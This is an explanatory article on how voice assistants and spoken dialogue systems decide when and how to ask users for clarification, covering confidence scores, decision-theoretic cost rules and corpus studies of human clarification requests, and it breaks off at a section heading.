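# Clarification requests in voice assistants and spoken dialogue

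## What a clarification request is and why speech changes its cost

A clarification request is a turn in conversation that asks a speaker to repeat, confirm or complete something they said, or to choose between its possible meanings. People make them without much thought ("Sorry?", "Which Peter?", "Thursday the fifth?"). Spoken dialogue systems, which are programs that hold a conversation by voice, make them too. The most familiar of these are voice assistants, sold to the public for everyday jobs such as timers, music and messages. Schlangen, in *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue*, separates clarification requests from ordinary questions by what they are about. An ordinary question such as "What time is it?" is about the world, while a clarification request such as "What did you say?" signals trouble in understanding an earlier utterance and asks the speaker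 to fix it.

A cook says "Set a timer for thirteen minutes" while a tap is running. "Thirteen" and "thirty" differ mostly in stress and the final "n", and the sound of the water masks the end of the word. The assistant's speech recogniser, which turns sound into words, produces two transcripts with nearly equal scores. The assistant can respond in one of six ways.

| Response | What the assistant does | What the cook has to do |
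|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | Starts a timer and plays a chime | Nothing, if the guess is right |
| Implicit confirmation | Starts a timer and says "Thirteen minutes, starting now" | Object if the number is wrong |
| Explicit confirmation | Asks "Did you say thirteen minutes?" and waits | Say yes or no |
| Targeted question | Asks "Thirteen or thirty?" or "A timer for how long?" | Supply the doubtful part |
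| Open request | Asks "Could you repeat that?" | Say the whole command again |
| Give up | Says "Sorry, I can't help with that" | Start over, or use the oven clock |

Explicit confirmations, targeted questions and open requests are all clarification requests. Implicit confirmation is closely related. The assistant shows how it understood the user and carries on, taking the lack of an objection as approval. In Schlangen's example, a travel system says "From Potsdam. To where?" to check the departure city while asking for the destination.

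People also check what they heard by repeating it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) includes a recorded British exchange in which one speaker gives an address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the other repeats the number as "Forty-one", and the first corrects it to nine. Repeating the number exposed the error without a question. This method only works if the listener is paying attention and willing to object. If a cook is looking in the fridge and not listening when an assistant says "Thirty minutes, starting now", her silence doesn't confirm that the time is right.

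Gabriel Skantze's thesis chapter *Miscommunication and error handling* sorts clarification requests by whether they concern all or part of an utterance, and by whether they ask for confirmation or repetition. For example, "Did you say red?" asks the speaker to confirm a part, while "What did you say?" asks them to repeat the whole utterance. The wording can vary within each type. *Implications for Generating Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues* (Rieser and Moore, 2005) shows that a listener might respond to "I want a flight to Edinburgh" with "Sorry?", "Edinburgh?", "Where?" or "You want a flight to...?" In the kitchen example, an open request discards most of what the assistant has already recognised, because the recogniser has high confidence in "set a timer" and "minutes" and has narrowed the number to two candidates.

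Real systems also have options that don't fit neatly in the table. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) gave a telephone system for booking conference rooms ten ways to recover when it could not interpret what a caller said at all. Besides asking callers to repeat or rephrase, it could list what they could say, move on to a different question, or stay silent so that they would speak again.

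### From sound to action

Most voice systems in use are cascaded, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026), a paper on making such systems listen and speak at once. A cascaded system is a chain of separate components, each of which works on the output of the one before. The cook's command passes through five steps:

1. Endpointing: a voice activity detector decides that she has finished speaking.
2. Recognition: the recogniser turns the sound into text.
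3. Interpretation: a language model or a simpler parser works out that she wants a timer and how long it should run.
4. Action: the system picks a service, here the clock, and sends it the command.
5. Reply: a synthetic voice speaks the response.

The doubt about the number starts in the recognition step. A classical recogniser compares candidate word sequences *W* for a stretch of sound *O* by multiplying P(*O*|*W*), the probability that those words would produce that sound, by P(*W*), the probability that anyone would say those words. The true probability of the words given the sound is this product divided by P(*O*), but recognisers usually leave out P(*O*) because it is the same for every candidate. As Skantze's chapter explains, the product therefore ranks "thirteen" against "thirty" but does not measure how likely the winner is to be right. That requires a confidence score, a component's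 own estimate that its output is correct, which engineers have to build separately, for instance by approximating P(*O*) or by training a model on signs of trouble. Newer recognisers, which use a single neural network from end to end, give probabilities more directly. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) reports that even in these recognisers, the spread of probability over all the candidates detects wrong words considerably better than the probability of the chosen one.

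The usual measure of a recogniser's quality is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If the transcript of the cook's command has "thirty" for "thirteen", one word in six is wrong, a rate of about 17%. If the recogniser had dropped the "a" instead, the rate would be the same but the timer would be right. So a low word error rate is a poor guide to how often an assistant needs to ask for clarification.

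A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without passing a transcript between components. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, ChatGPT's voice feature first used a cascade of three models, then a single model that still took turns, and since 2026 has used GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, which listens and speaks at the same time. The older versions relied on a small turn detector to guess when the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani's *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* explains that guessing too early cuts the user off and guessing too late makes the reply sluggish. GPT-Live has no turn detector. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, it still passes web searches and harder reasoning to another model.

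Direct access to the sound should help with a case like the cook's, since stress is one of the cues that separate the two numbers. The evidence for that is weak so far and comes from older models. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared speech models with cascades built on the same language model. On a news-sorting task, when the speech model Ultravox and its matching cascade were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 96% of the time. Billa also found the literal transcript forming in Ultravox's layers. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, resembled its cascade much less. Noise hurt the speech models more than the cascades. Gemini 2.0 Flash led a cascade by 2 percentage points at judging sentiment in clean audio, but trailed it by 5.6 when background chatter was as loud as the speaker.

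### Where the doubt comes from

Noise is only one source of uncertainty, and the source determines which question can help. Asking someone to repeat works best for noise, because the second attempt may come at a quieter moment, but it doesn't help with words that sound identical. Parashar and colleagues therefore train their error detector to estimate whether the recogniser's output would improve if the same words arrived in cleaner sound, which is a narrower target than detecting any wrong word.

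Unfamiliar words are harder to handle because a recogniser with a fixed vocabulary cannot output a surname or band name that is missing from it, and substitutes the closest match. Asking the user to repeat the name usually produces the same wrong guess, so asking them to spell it makes more sense. Cut-off speech needs a different request. If the cook pauses after "Set a timer for" and the endpointing step ends her turn, the assistant can usefully ask "For how long?", although waiting another moment might have made the question unnecessary.

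The system transcribes other commands perfectly but still cannot carry them out with confidence. "Send the file to Peter" is ambiguous if the user knows two Peters, and "Play *Dune*" could be meant for the film, audiobook or music service. Repeating the command doesn't help in these cases. The user has to choose, unless the system can use stored preferences, context or a lookup to resolve the ambiguity without asking, which is called internal resolution.

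Context can also resolve doubt about which word the user said. Schlangen imagines a British travel service whose recogniser cannot distinguish "Brighton" from "Boston" in a request for a train. No trains run from Britain to Boston, so the service does not need to ask. The cook's assistant might likewise use the recipe it has just read aloud to work out which time the cook said, if the recipe mentions only one of the two.

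### Four levels of understanding

Conversation requires grounding as well as correct transcripts. Grounding is the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other, and Clark and Brennan add that they need to do so only well enough for current purposes. Booking a flight, for example, requires more certainty than setting a pasta timer. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much doubt there is, how much harm an error would do, and how much time and effort checking takes.

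The psychologist Herbert Clark divides this work into four levels, which Paek (2003) describes in *Toward a Taxonomy of Communication Errors*. The listener has to attend to the speaker, hear the words, understand what the speaker means, and take up what the speaker proposes. Suppose the cook says only "The pasta needs thirteen minutes." An assistant that wasn't attending might ask "Were you talking to me?" One that didn't hear the number clearly might ask "Thirteen or thirty?" One that heard the words but wasn't sure what they meant might ask "Thirteen in total, or thirteen more?" And because the remark isn't literally a command, an assistant that understood it might still ask "Do you want me to set a timer?"

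A failure at one level blocks every level above it, since nobody can understand words they have not heard. Success at one level is also evidence of success at the levels below it. If the cook hears "Thirteen in total, or thirteen more?", she knows the number was heard, whereas after "Sorry?" she has to guess whether to speak louder, rephrase or explain.

Paek points out that software can break this order. Each of the four levels can be in doubt or not, which gives sixteen combinations, but only five make sense between people. A system made of separate components can produce the other eleven, because uncertainty in one component isn't necessarily passed to the next. If the recogniser passes on "thirty" as plain text without its score, the interpreting step processes the number as if it were certain, even when it was about as likely to be wrong as right.

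Bohus and Rudnicky used the same levels to trace failures in their room-booking system. An endpointing error truncated what the caller said. A recognition error turned "Thursday morning" into "Friday morning". At the level of meaning, the system could handle "cancel reservation" but had no rule for "erase reservation", which a present-day language model would easily interpret. At the top level, a caller might ask whether a room had windows, which the system could not answer however often the caller repeated the question.

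### Errors that the system notices and errors that it misses

If the assistant wrongly picks "thirty" and starts the clock, this is a misunderstanding, because the system has accepted a wrong reading without detecting the error. If no reading scores well enough to use, the result is a non-understanding, which the system can detect. Bohus and Rudnicky observe that misunderstandings are hard to detect, but that there are only a few, familiar ways to handle them, chiefly explicit and implicit confirmation. After a non-understanding, the system often cannot tell what caused the problem, and it has many possible responses to choose from.

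Designers can reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. Many systems compare the confidence score with thresholds. They reject the lowest-scoring inputs and ask for a repetition, ask the user to confirm the middle ones, and accept the highest without asking. Raising the acceptance threshold gives the cook fewer wrong timers but more questions. Skantze argues that designers should not always aim for equal numbers of the two errors, because a non-understanding makes the user repeat themselves, while a misunderstanding can lead to a wrong action and leave a false assumption that later turns build on.

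All of this assumes that the system detects its own failure. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) masked the part of a recording that contained the answer to a question, so a human listener could not have answered either. They tested seven models, including the now superseded GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and most seldom asked for the missing part.

### What speech adds to the price of a question

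The cook's problem is easy to solve on a phone screen, where the assistant shows two buttons, 13 and 30, and she taps one. Clark and Brennan argue that the effort of reaching understanding depends on the medium. Clarifying a request by voice takes more effort for four reasons.

The cook cannot skim a spoken question because she hears it one word at a time. She has to listen to it, answer it and then wait through the latency again, which is the gap between the end of her speech and the start of the system's reply. The timer starts late unless the system subtracts the delay.

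Asking a question also takes up a speaking turn. Two people can talk at once only briefly, so while the assistant speaks, the cook must wait or talk over it. Talking over it helps only if the system supports barge-in, meaning it can hear her while it is speaking. Anyone else talking in the kitchen is also competing to be heard.

Listeners also have to remember what was said. A written list of five radio stations stays on the screen, but someone hearing the list has to remember the first station while listening to the fifth. This doesn't matter for a question as short as "Thirteen or thirty?", but it does for many questions about services or contacts, which are longer.

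Finally, the recogniser may mishear the answer too, since it comes through the same microphone with the same tap running. "Thirteen or thirty?" asks the cook to say one of the two words that the recogniser has just failed to tell apart. "Did you say thirteen, one three?" may be safer, because the cook can answer yes or no. Even a careful answer can be misheard. In one failed case in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng and colleagues, 2026), the user spelled out a name, D-U-N-Z-O, and the system wrote "Zoe".

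## Calculating when a spoken question is worth asking

Systems that compare the confidence score with thresholds often divide it into four bands. They accept the reading in the highest band, confirm it implicitly in the second, confirm it explicitly in the third and reject it in the lowest. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, objects that designers usually set the boundaries by intuition. The bands also depend only on how uncertain the system is, and ignore the consequences of a mistake and the effort of checking. Paek and Horvitz (2003), in *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, criticise a similar rule, under which a system asks whenever its confidence is below some value *n* and it has not already asked more than *m* times. They write that it is unclear how to choose *n* and *m*.

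### The basic rule

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best reading of a command is right, and *E* the cost of acting on a wrong one. Let *Q* be the cost of asking a question and hearing the answer, and *r* the chance that the reading is still wrong afterwards. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*. Asking first costs *Q* every time, plus *rE* for the mistakes that remain. Asking is therefore cheaper when

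(1 − *p* − *r*)*E* > *Q*

The part in brackets is how much the question reduces the chance of a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that the exchange takes 4 seconds and the assistant is 75% sure the cook said "thirteen". The table gives the expected time lost with each choice, in seconds.

| Cost of a wrong action | Act now | Ask, answer always understood (*r* = 0) | Ask, reading still wrong one time in ten (*r* = 0.1) |
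|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 3 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 60 seconds | 15 | 4 | 10 |

If the assistant always understands the answer (*r* = 0), asking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 16 seconds. If its reading is still wrong one time in ten (*r* = 0.1), the break-even point rises to about 27 seconds. In both cases, the assistant should act without asking when a mistake would waste 12 seconds and ask when it would waste 60. If *r* reaches 0.25, the question doesn't reduce the chance of a mistake, so it isn't worth asking however much time a mistake would waste.

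Solving the inequality for *p* shows that fixed bands fail because the right threshold depends on how much time a mistake wastes. With *r* = 0, the assistant should act without asking once it is 67% sure if a mistake wastes 12 seconds, but only once it is 93% sure if a mistake wastes 60. More generally, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a fixed probability threshold is guaranteed to be optimal only if the other features of the action stay the same or the calculation properly averages over them.

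Speech can change all four terms. Background noise lowers *p*. A spoken exchange takes time, which raises *Q*, and each option the assistant reads out raises it further. The risk of mishearing the answer raises *r*. *E* can rise too, because a wrong timer that nobody can see may run for half an hour before anyone notices. More doubt about the command strengthens the case for asking, but a slower and less reliable answer weakens it. If tapping a button on a phone takes 1 second and never fails, the same 25% doubt justifies a question as soon as a mistake would waste more than 4 seconds. The spoken question in the last column is justified only if a mistake would waste nearly seven times as long.

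The same arithmetic helps to choose between questions, since the best one has the lowest *Q* + *rE*. Suppose "Thirteen or thirty?" takes 3 seconds but leaves a 15% chance of error, and "Did you say thirteen, one three?" takes 5 seconds and leaves a 2% chance. If a mistake adds 60 seconds, the short question takes an average of 12 seconds in total and the long one 6.2.

In decision theory, a question's value of information is how much its answer is expected to improve the outcome. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this to an assistant with many possible interpretations of a request and many questions it could ask. For each question, the assistant calculates how much better its best action would be after each possible answer, weights these improvements by the answers' probabilities, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question's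 net value is positive. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the assistant is.

### Costs measured in syllables

Skantze replaced invented costs with ones estimated from recorded conversations with HIGGINS, a Swedish research system that guided pedestrians through a simulated city. The system had to infer the user's location from descriptions such as "I can see a red building." Sixteen people had used it, producing 2,007 utterances.

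He measured effort as the number of syllables that the user and system spoke. This could measure both a short check and a long detour, and of the efficiency measures he tried, total syllables predicted users' satisfaction best (R² = 0.62, or about 62% of the variation). The next table gives the effort he assigned to each response. *S* is the number of syllables in the system's check, *M* the number that a misunderstanding adds, and *R* the number needed to recover information that the system heard correctly but discarded.

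| Response | Cost if the recogniser was right | Cost if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | *M* |
| Implicit confirmation | *S* + 0.1 | *S* + 1.2 + 0.82*M* |
| Explicit confirmation | *S* + 1.4 + 0.33*R* | *S* + 2.1 |
| Reject | *R* | 0 |

For each response, the system multiplies the first cost by *p* and the second by 1 − *p* and adds them, then picks the response with the lowest total. The small added numbers mostly account for the user's replies. 0.82 is the share of wrong implicit confirmations that users failed to correct, and 0.33 is the share of correct explicit confirmations that they failed to confirm. Both shares are high, and Skantze suggests this is because users often did not realise what a fragment such as "Red?" was for, as the system had no elaborate model of intonation and few systems used such fragments.

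*M* and *R* depend on how much the doubtful word would tell the system. Let *h* be the share of possible locations that the word would rule out. A complete search for the user's position took 97 syllables on average, and a wrong word forces a restart only if it rules out the true location, so *M* = 97*h*. For *R*, the two sides spent 15 syllables on average for each useful piece of information that the system accepted, and an average piece ruled out 33.6% of the remaining locations. A word that rules out more is worth several average pieces, so

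*R* = 15 × log(1 − *h*) / log(1 − 0.336)

The calculation uses logarithms because each piece of information removes a fraction of the remaining locations. If an average piece removed half the locations, a word that removed three quarters would be worth two average pieces.

A mailbox rules out 78.2% of the locations in the virtual city, and a two-storey building only 11.8%. Asking to be taken to a cash machine (ATM) is different, because the error may not surface until the user has walked to the wrong place. Skantze put *M* at 261.6 syllables in that case and *R* at 15. He presented the results as graphs, and solving his equations gives these ranges of *p*:

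| Uncertain word | *M* | *R* | Reject | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mailbox" | 75.9 | 55.8 | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| "Two" (storey) | 11.4 | 4.6 | Below 0.71 | Never | Never | Above 0.71 |
| "ATM" | 261.6 | 15.0 | Below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | Never | Above 0.96 |

So at 75% confidence the system should ask about the mailbox and the cash machine but accept the number of storeys without asking. Implicit confirmation is rarely the best choice, because users ignore it four times in five, which makes it little safer than not checking at all. The result that the system should never ask about the storeys also depends on how poorly these questions worked. If users had always confirmed a correct reading, asking would be the best response at confidence levels between about 58% and 78%. A clearer wording such as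 "Did you say two?" uses more syllables but might fail less often, and designers can use the equations to test whether it would be an improvement.

The method treats one word at a time as right or wrong, and extending it to two words requires four states, sixteen actions and 64 costs. It also ignores that asking can supply the right word as well as remove the wrong one. In an example from the longer version in Skantze's thesis, the system mishears "green" as "red" and asks "Red?", which can prompt the user to say "No, green". The estimates come from conversations that used hand-set thresholds. Using the new thresholds would change how people responded, so designers would have to re-estimate the costs and repeat the process. Skantze had not yet tested whether a system using his thresholds did better than one with hand-set thresholds.

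### What errors cost in a flight-booking system

In an earlier study of Carnegie Mellon University's telephone travel-planning system, Bohus and Rudnicky found that the exact threshold can matter surprisingly little. They analysed 134 calls in *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation in the CMU Communicator* (2002), using an approach they had published in *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001). For each call, they counted the correct pieces of information the system took in per turn, subtracted the incorrect ones, and used regression to estimate how much each kind of error reduced the result.

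An earlier version of their model gave nearly the same penalty to wrongly accepting an utterance (1.46) as to wrongly rejecting one (1.44). They then noticed that some of the wrongly accepted utterances had contained nothing the system could use, so it had told the caller that it had not understood, just as it would after a rejection. Once they separated out these cases, the penalty was 2.12 for accepting wrong information and 1.33 for rejecting a correct utterance, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. On these figures, one more wrong acceptance in every ten turns lowers the net intake by about 0.21 pieces of information per turn, from an average of 0.71. The final model accounted for 94% of the variation between calls.

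Bohus and Rudnicky found that the total cost barely changed between a threshold of 0, which accepts everything, and a threshold of 0.5. Their explanation is that the system misheard relatively little and that callers could easily overwrite a wrong city or date. In calls with few errors, the best threshold was 0. In terms of the basic rule, *E* was small. The result shouldn't be applied to commands that are hard to undo. The study also did not compare accepting with asking a well-aimed question, because the system had only simple ways to clarify.

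### Questions that pay off later

The basic rule assumes that the assistant acts right after the first answer, which can make a question look less useful than it is. Suppose the recogniser hears the cook's number correctly three times in four, each attempt is independent, and a wrong timer wastes 120 seconds. After one hearing of "thirteen", acting wastes 30 seconds on average. If the assistant asks her to repeat the number, the second hearing agrees with the first 62.5% of the time, which makes the assistant 90% sure. If the two hearings disagree, it is 50% sure. Averaged over both outcomes, the chance of error is still 25%, so under the basic rule the question wastes 4 seconds.

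The assistant can instead ask once more whenever the two hearings disagree, which lowers the chance of error to about 16%. It then asks 1.4 questions on average, and the total expected time lost falls to about 24 seconds. The first repetition is worth requesting only because the assistant can request another. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic because the same running tap may drown out all of them.

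Sequential models do this kind of calculation. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) treats grounding as a series of decisions. Its architecture, Quartet, estimates the probability that understanding has failed at each of Clark's four levels. For every possible action *a*, the system computes its expected utility, the sum over possible situations *h* of P(*h*) × *u*(*a*, *h*), where *u* is how good the action would be in that situation. It takes the action with the highest expected utility. The prototype receptionist used a camera to estimate whether the visitor was facing the screen, which helped it tell a poorly heard request from a conversation with somebody else.

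Their later system, DeepListener, also carried its probabilities from one turn to the next. A system with a fixed threshold treats a repeated command as new, so if the repetition also scores low, it asks again. DeepListener could combine the evidence from both. In one session that Paek and Horvitz describe, the system offered to schedule something from an email and first picked up what was probably background talk. It then picked up an answer too uncertain to act on and asked the user to repeat it. The user said yes in different words, and the combined evidence was strong enough for the system to go ahead.

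DeepListener still chose the best action one turn at a time. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) plans over the rest of the conversation. The system cannot observe what the user wants, so it keeps a belief *b*, a probability for every possibility, and updates it after each thing it hears. The value of a belief is

V(*b*) = max over actions *a* of [ R(*b*, *a*) + Σ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) V(*b*′) ]

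Here R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a question because it takes time. The sum runs over everything the system might hear next (*o*), and *b*′ is the belief that would result. V appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of the resulting belief, which accounts for any further questions. In his thesis, Skantze credits Williams and Young (2007) with combining this kind of planning, confidence scores and several competing interpretations in one framework.

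V is hard to compute. A belief is a list of probabilities, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reports that early work on "toy" systems confirmed the method's benefits but also exposed problems with applying it directly. Exact optimisation was still intractable when Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) published their review, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, and practical systems relied on approximations. Paek and Horvitz had used a simpler method that considers only the next piece of evidence, which earlier research had found to be a reasonable substitute. This method fails when no single answer is enough, as the example of the two repetitions shows.

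Language models now let an assistant look a short way ahead without a hand-built list of user goals. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had one propose what a user might want, simulate the user's answers, and estimate the value of asking and of acting. The assistant asks only if asking has the higher estimated value. On a set of household tasks, it met 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than always asking. The users were simulated and communicated in text, so the experiment leaves out mishearing and the time speech takes.

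These experiments also covered users' ability to object after a wrong action, which the basic rule includes only implicitly in *E*. When corrections took little effort, the assistant often calculated that asking first would gain nothing. Whether that holds for speech depends on people noticing the mistake and speaking up. *The cost of errors in a spoken language system* (Hirschman and Pao, 1993) reports that users detected the system's misunderstandings in over 85% of cases, whereas Skantze's users let 82% of wrong implicit confirmations pass. The systems were different, and someone may notice an error without correcting it, but anyone designing an assistant that relies on corrections needs to know which result is closer to how its users behave.

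### Whether people weigh doubt against cost

People seem to make a rough version of the same calculation. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with written scenarios.

In the first, 125 participants chose how to answer a question, such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" at a bar. The customer was either almost certain to want one kind of drink or equally likely to want either of two, and the bar had four or eight drinks in total. Participants could list everything, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. With eight drinks, they asked more often when the customer's preference was uncertain. With four, uncertainty made no credible difference to how often they asked, and they listed everything instead. So they asked mainly when listing everything, the safe alternative, would have been long-winded.

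The second experiment was closer to a voice command. Its 120 participants (two were later excluded) read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated their likelihood of taking each action from 0 to 100. Some mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings for asking a clarifying question rose by about 20 points when uncertainty went from none to some, but did not rise further when the options went from two to three. Over the same two steps, ratings for acting directly fell by 26 points and then by another 8. Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points (95% interval 0.4 to 8.5).

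To explain the first experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues used expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. In the timer example this is (1 − *p*)*E*. In their model, the chance of asking rises smoothly as expected regret passes a cut-off, and this cut-off plays much the same part as *Q*. The model fitted the rate of questions well, and better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or cost. It didn't fit all the answers, partly because participants tended to pick whichever kind of drink the scenario had mentioned last.

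There is good evidence that people consider both factors, but weaker evidence that they combine them as the inequality requires. Uncertainty should matter more when a mistake is serious, yet in the second experiment it raised the rating for asking by 21 points when stakes were high and 19 when they were low, with overlapping intervals. The smallest doubt participants faced was a choice between two cabinets, so someone who asks whenever there is any doubt would give much the same ratings as someone who calculates. Telling them apart would require a case of slight doubt, say 5%. The experimenters also never varied the burden of asking, which is the term in the inequality that speech changes most directly.

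### Unreliable confidence and the price of irritation

All these calculations need a value for *p*, and a recogniser's confidence score may not be a probability. For the timer with a 60-second mistake, a 4-second question and *r* = 0, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 93% sure. If the score is 0.95 but readings with that score are right only 75% of the time, the assistant acts and loses 15 seconds on average, when asking would have taken 4. Timing the mistake and the question more precisely doesn't help, because the error is in the score.

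Designers can correct the scores if they have recordings and someone to transcribe them. In his thesis, Skantze sorted the words that HIGGINS had recognised into ten groups by score and counted how many in each group were right. Groups with higher scores had a larger share of correct words, and a simple curve converted scores into that share almost perfectly. But most of the scores lay close to the middle, so even after conversion they did little to separate correct words from incorrect ones. A curve from one setting also may not hold in a noisier one.

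Small errors in *p* are less serious than they seem, because acting and asking have almost the same expected loss near the threshold. If the true chance in the timer example is 92% and not 95%, acting loses 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for asking. The travel-planning study found something similar for a whole system. A confident misreading is dangerous when the command is hard to undo, so it makes sense to confirm such commands even at a high score, as Skantze's figures for the cash machine suggest.

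The other objection is that seconds and syllables don't measure how annoying a question is. Three short requests to repeat may bother someone more than one long explanation. Skantze accepts in his thesis that frustration at being checked may lower satisfaction, separately from the time it takes. Tsvilodub and colleagues add that a question can make the asker look incompetent, and they see no obvious common unit for comparing wasted time with a broken door.

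Paek and Horvitz reply that utilities don't have to be in seconds, since only how people rank and trade off the outcomes matters. DeepListener let users or designers set these preferences with sliders and draw a curve showing how the penalty for a repair grows as the system repeats it. In their example, the first three repairs hardly bother the user, and after that the penalty climbs steeply. In the basic rule, *Q* would then depend on how many questions the assistant had already asked, so it might ask once about an uncertain timer request but not a fourth time. The calculation then includes irritation, but it is still only as accurate as people's guesses about their own patience.

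Satisfaction ratings could replace the guesses, but Bohus and Rudnicky had ratings for only 35 calls and found them inconsistent from one caller to another. A company with many users can learn from data when to ask, as Amazon has done. A designer who can't measure irritation can still limit the number of interruptions and ask only the questions with the highest value.

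## How people ask each other for clarification

Researchers who build dialogue systems have often started by studying recordings of human conversations to learn when people ask for clarification and how they word it. Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001), in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, used the British National Corpus, which includes ten million words of transcribed English dialogue. They took 200 turns from each of 59 transcripts, about 150,000 words in total, and marked every clarification request. Requests made up just under 3% of sentences, or just under 4% once they left out lessons, meetings and other formal settings.

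They sorted the requests by form, with these results:

| Form | Share of requests | Example from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 30.7% | "Eh?" |
| Repeated fragment | 29.1% | "Two people?" |
| Question that repeats nothing | 13.6% | "What do you mean?" |
| Question word alone | 12.8% | "Who?" |
| Repetition of the whole sentence | 5.3% | "You phoned him?" |
| Completion of an unfinished sentence | 3.8% | "Tacos?" |
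| Repetition with a question word in the doubtful place | 3.6% | "He's what?" |
| Repetition that stops just before the doubtful word | 0.5% | "Some?", after a request for "some toast" |

They also coded what each asker wanted to know. Nearly half of the requests (46.5%) checked what the speaker was stating or asking, 35% asked which words the speaker had used, and 14.5% asked what a word or name referred to. A stock phrase was usually a request to repeat the words, but a repeated fragment could have any of these purposes.

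People usually ask for clarification right away. Of the 374 clarification requests whose distance Purver and colleagues measured, 291 (78%) were about the sentence just before, and over 96% were about one of the last four. The longest gap was 15 sentences, in a classroom where many people were talking. They concluded that a system needs to remember only about ten sentences to interpret almost any clarification request a user makes. Only one person coded the data, so they could not yet say how reliable the categories were.

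### Sorting requests by cause

Schlangen objects that these categories don't record what went wrong. If someone asks "Did Bo leave?" and the listener replies "Who?", the listener may have missed the name, or may have heard it without knowing who Bo is. Repeating the name solves only the first problem. His own scheme classifies a request by the step at which understanding failed. It starts from Clark's four levels and splits the third, understanding what the speaker means, into smaller steps:

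| What the listener could not do | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognise a word | "What does 'kowtow' mean?" |
| Work out the structure of the sentence | Asking whether "I saw a man with a telescope" means that the man was holding it |
| Identify a person or thing | "Which Peter?" |
| Choose between senses of a word | Asking whether "the bank" is a financial one or a riverbank |
| Connect the sentence to the one before | A judge who hears "Max fell. John pushed him" asks whether the push caused the fall |

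Like Skantze's thesis chapter, the scheme separates requests for confirmation from requests for repetition, and requests that point to a particular part of the utterance from those that don't.

In *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues*, Rodríguez and Schlangen (2004) applied a simpler version to 22 conversations in which one person told another how to build a model plane. They found 230 clarification requests in 3,962 turns (5.8%). Just over half were about which object, place or action the speaker meant, 22% were about the speaker's intention, and only 12% were about hearing.

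They could not settle on one cause for 14% of the requests, and an example from the British corpus shows why. A man mentions "spunyarn", and his listener says "Spunyarn?" He confirms the word, and the listener then asks what spunyarn is (tarred rope). Purver and colleagues took this as evidence that the man had misinterpreted the first question, which was about the meaning. Rodríguez and Schlangen think it equally likely that the listener first checked the sound and then asked about the meaning. We can't tell which is right from a transcript, but a recording may help, because they found that intonation was related to purpose. Speakers who said "Peter?" with a rising tone tended to be checking the word, while those who used a falling tone tended to be asking which Peter.

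### How the task and the channel change the questions

Rieser and Moore applied an extended version of the same scheme to 31 telephone calls in which an experienced travel agent booked real trips for researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. They compared the calls with the German conversations and the British corpus. Their figures for the British corpus differ somewhat from those above because they come from a later version of the study by Purver and colleagues.

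| | Everyday British talk | Building a model, face to face | Booking travel by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that are clarification requests | 3.9% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| Requests about the utterance just before | 84.4% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Requests that offer a reading to confirm | 46.6% | 61.7% | 73.5% |
| Requests for a repetition | 39.5% | 14.8% | 19.8% |
| Requests that got no response | 17.0% | 8.7% | 6.1% |
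| Requests caused by a hearing problem | Not coded | 11.7% | 30.6% |

Rieser and Moore describe people doing a task as cautious but efficient. They often check things they have probably understood, but phrase the question so that the answer can be short. For example, when a customer gave a date without a month, the agent suggested the most likely month instead of asking "Which month?" About 80% of the requests in the travel calls pointed to a specific part of the utterance, and 64% got a yes or no. Under the basic rule, a booking error is serious (a high *E*), which justifies more questions, and offering a guess reduces the effort each question takes (a low *Q*).

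The reasons people asked for clarification depended on the medium. People building a model together could see the same parts and used words such as "there" and "that one", which led to 27% of their requests. Such words led to one request on the telephone. Only callers sometimes had to ask whether the other person was still on the line. Hearing problems caused almost three times as large a share of requests on the telephone as in the building task, probably because the line was poor.

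The comparison can't isolate any of these influences, because the three sets of recordings differ in language, task and medium at once. The difference in how often people asked is also less certain than the differences in how they asked, because only the model builders asked significantly more often than people in everyday talk. Rieser and Moore acknowledge that the low response rate in the British corpus may partly reflect group conversations and poor recordings.

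### Whether clarification is rare

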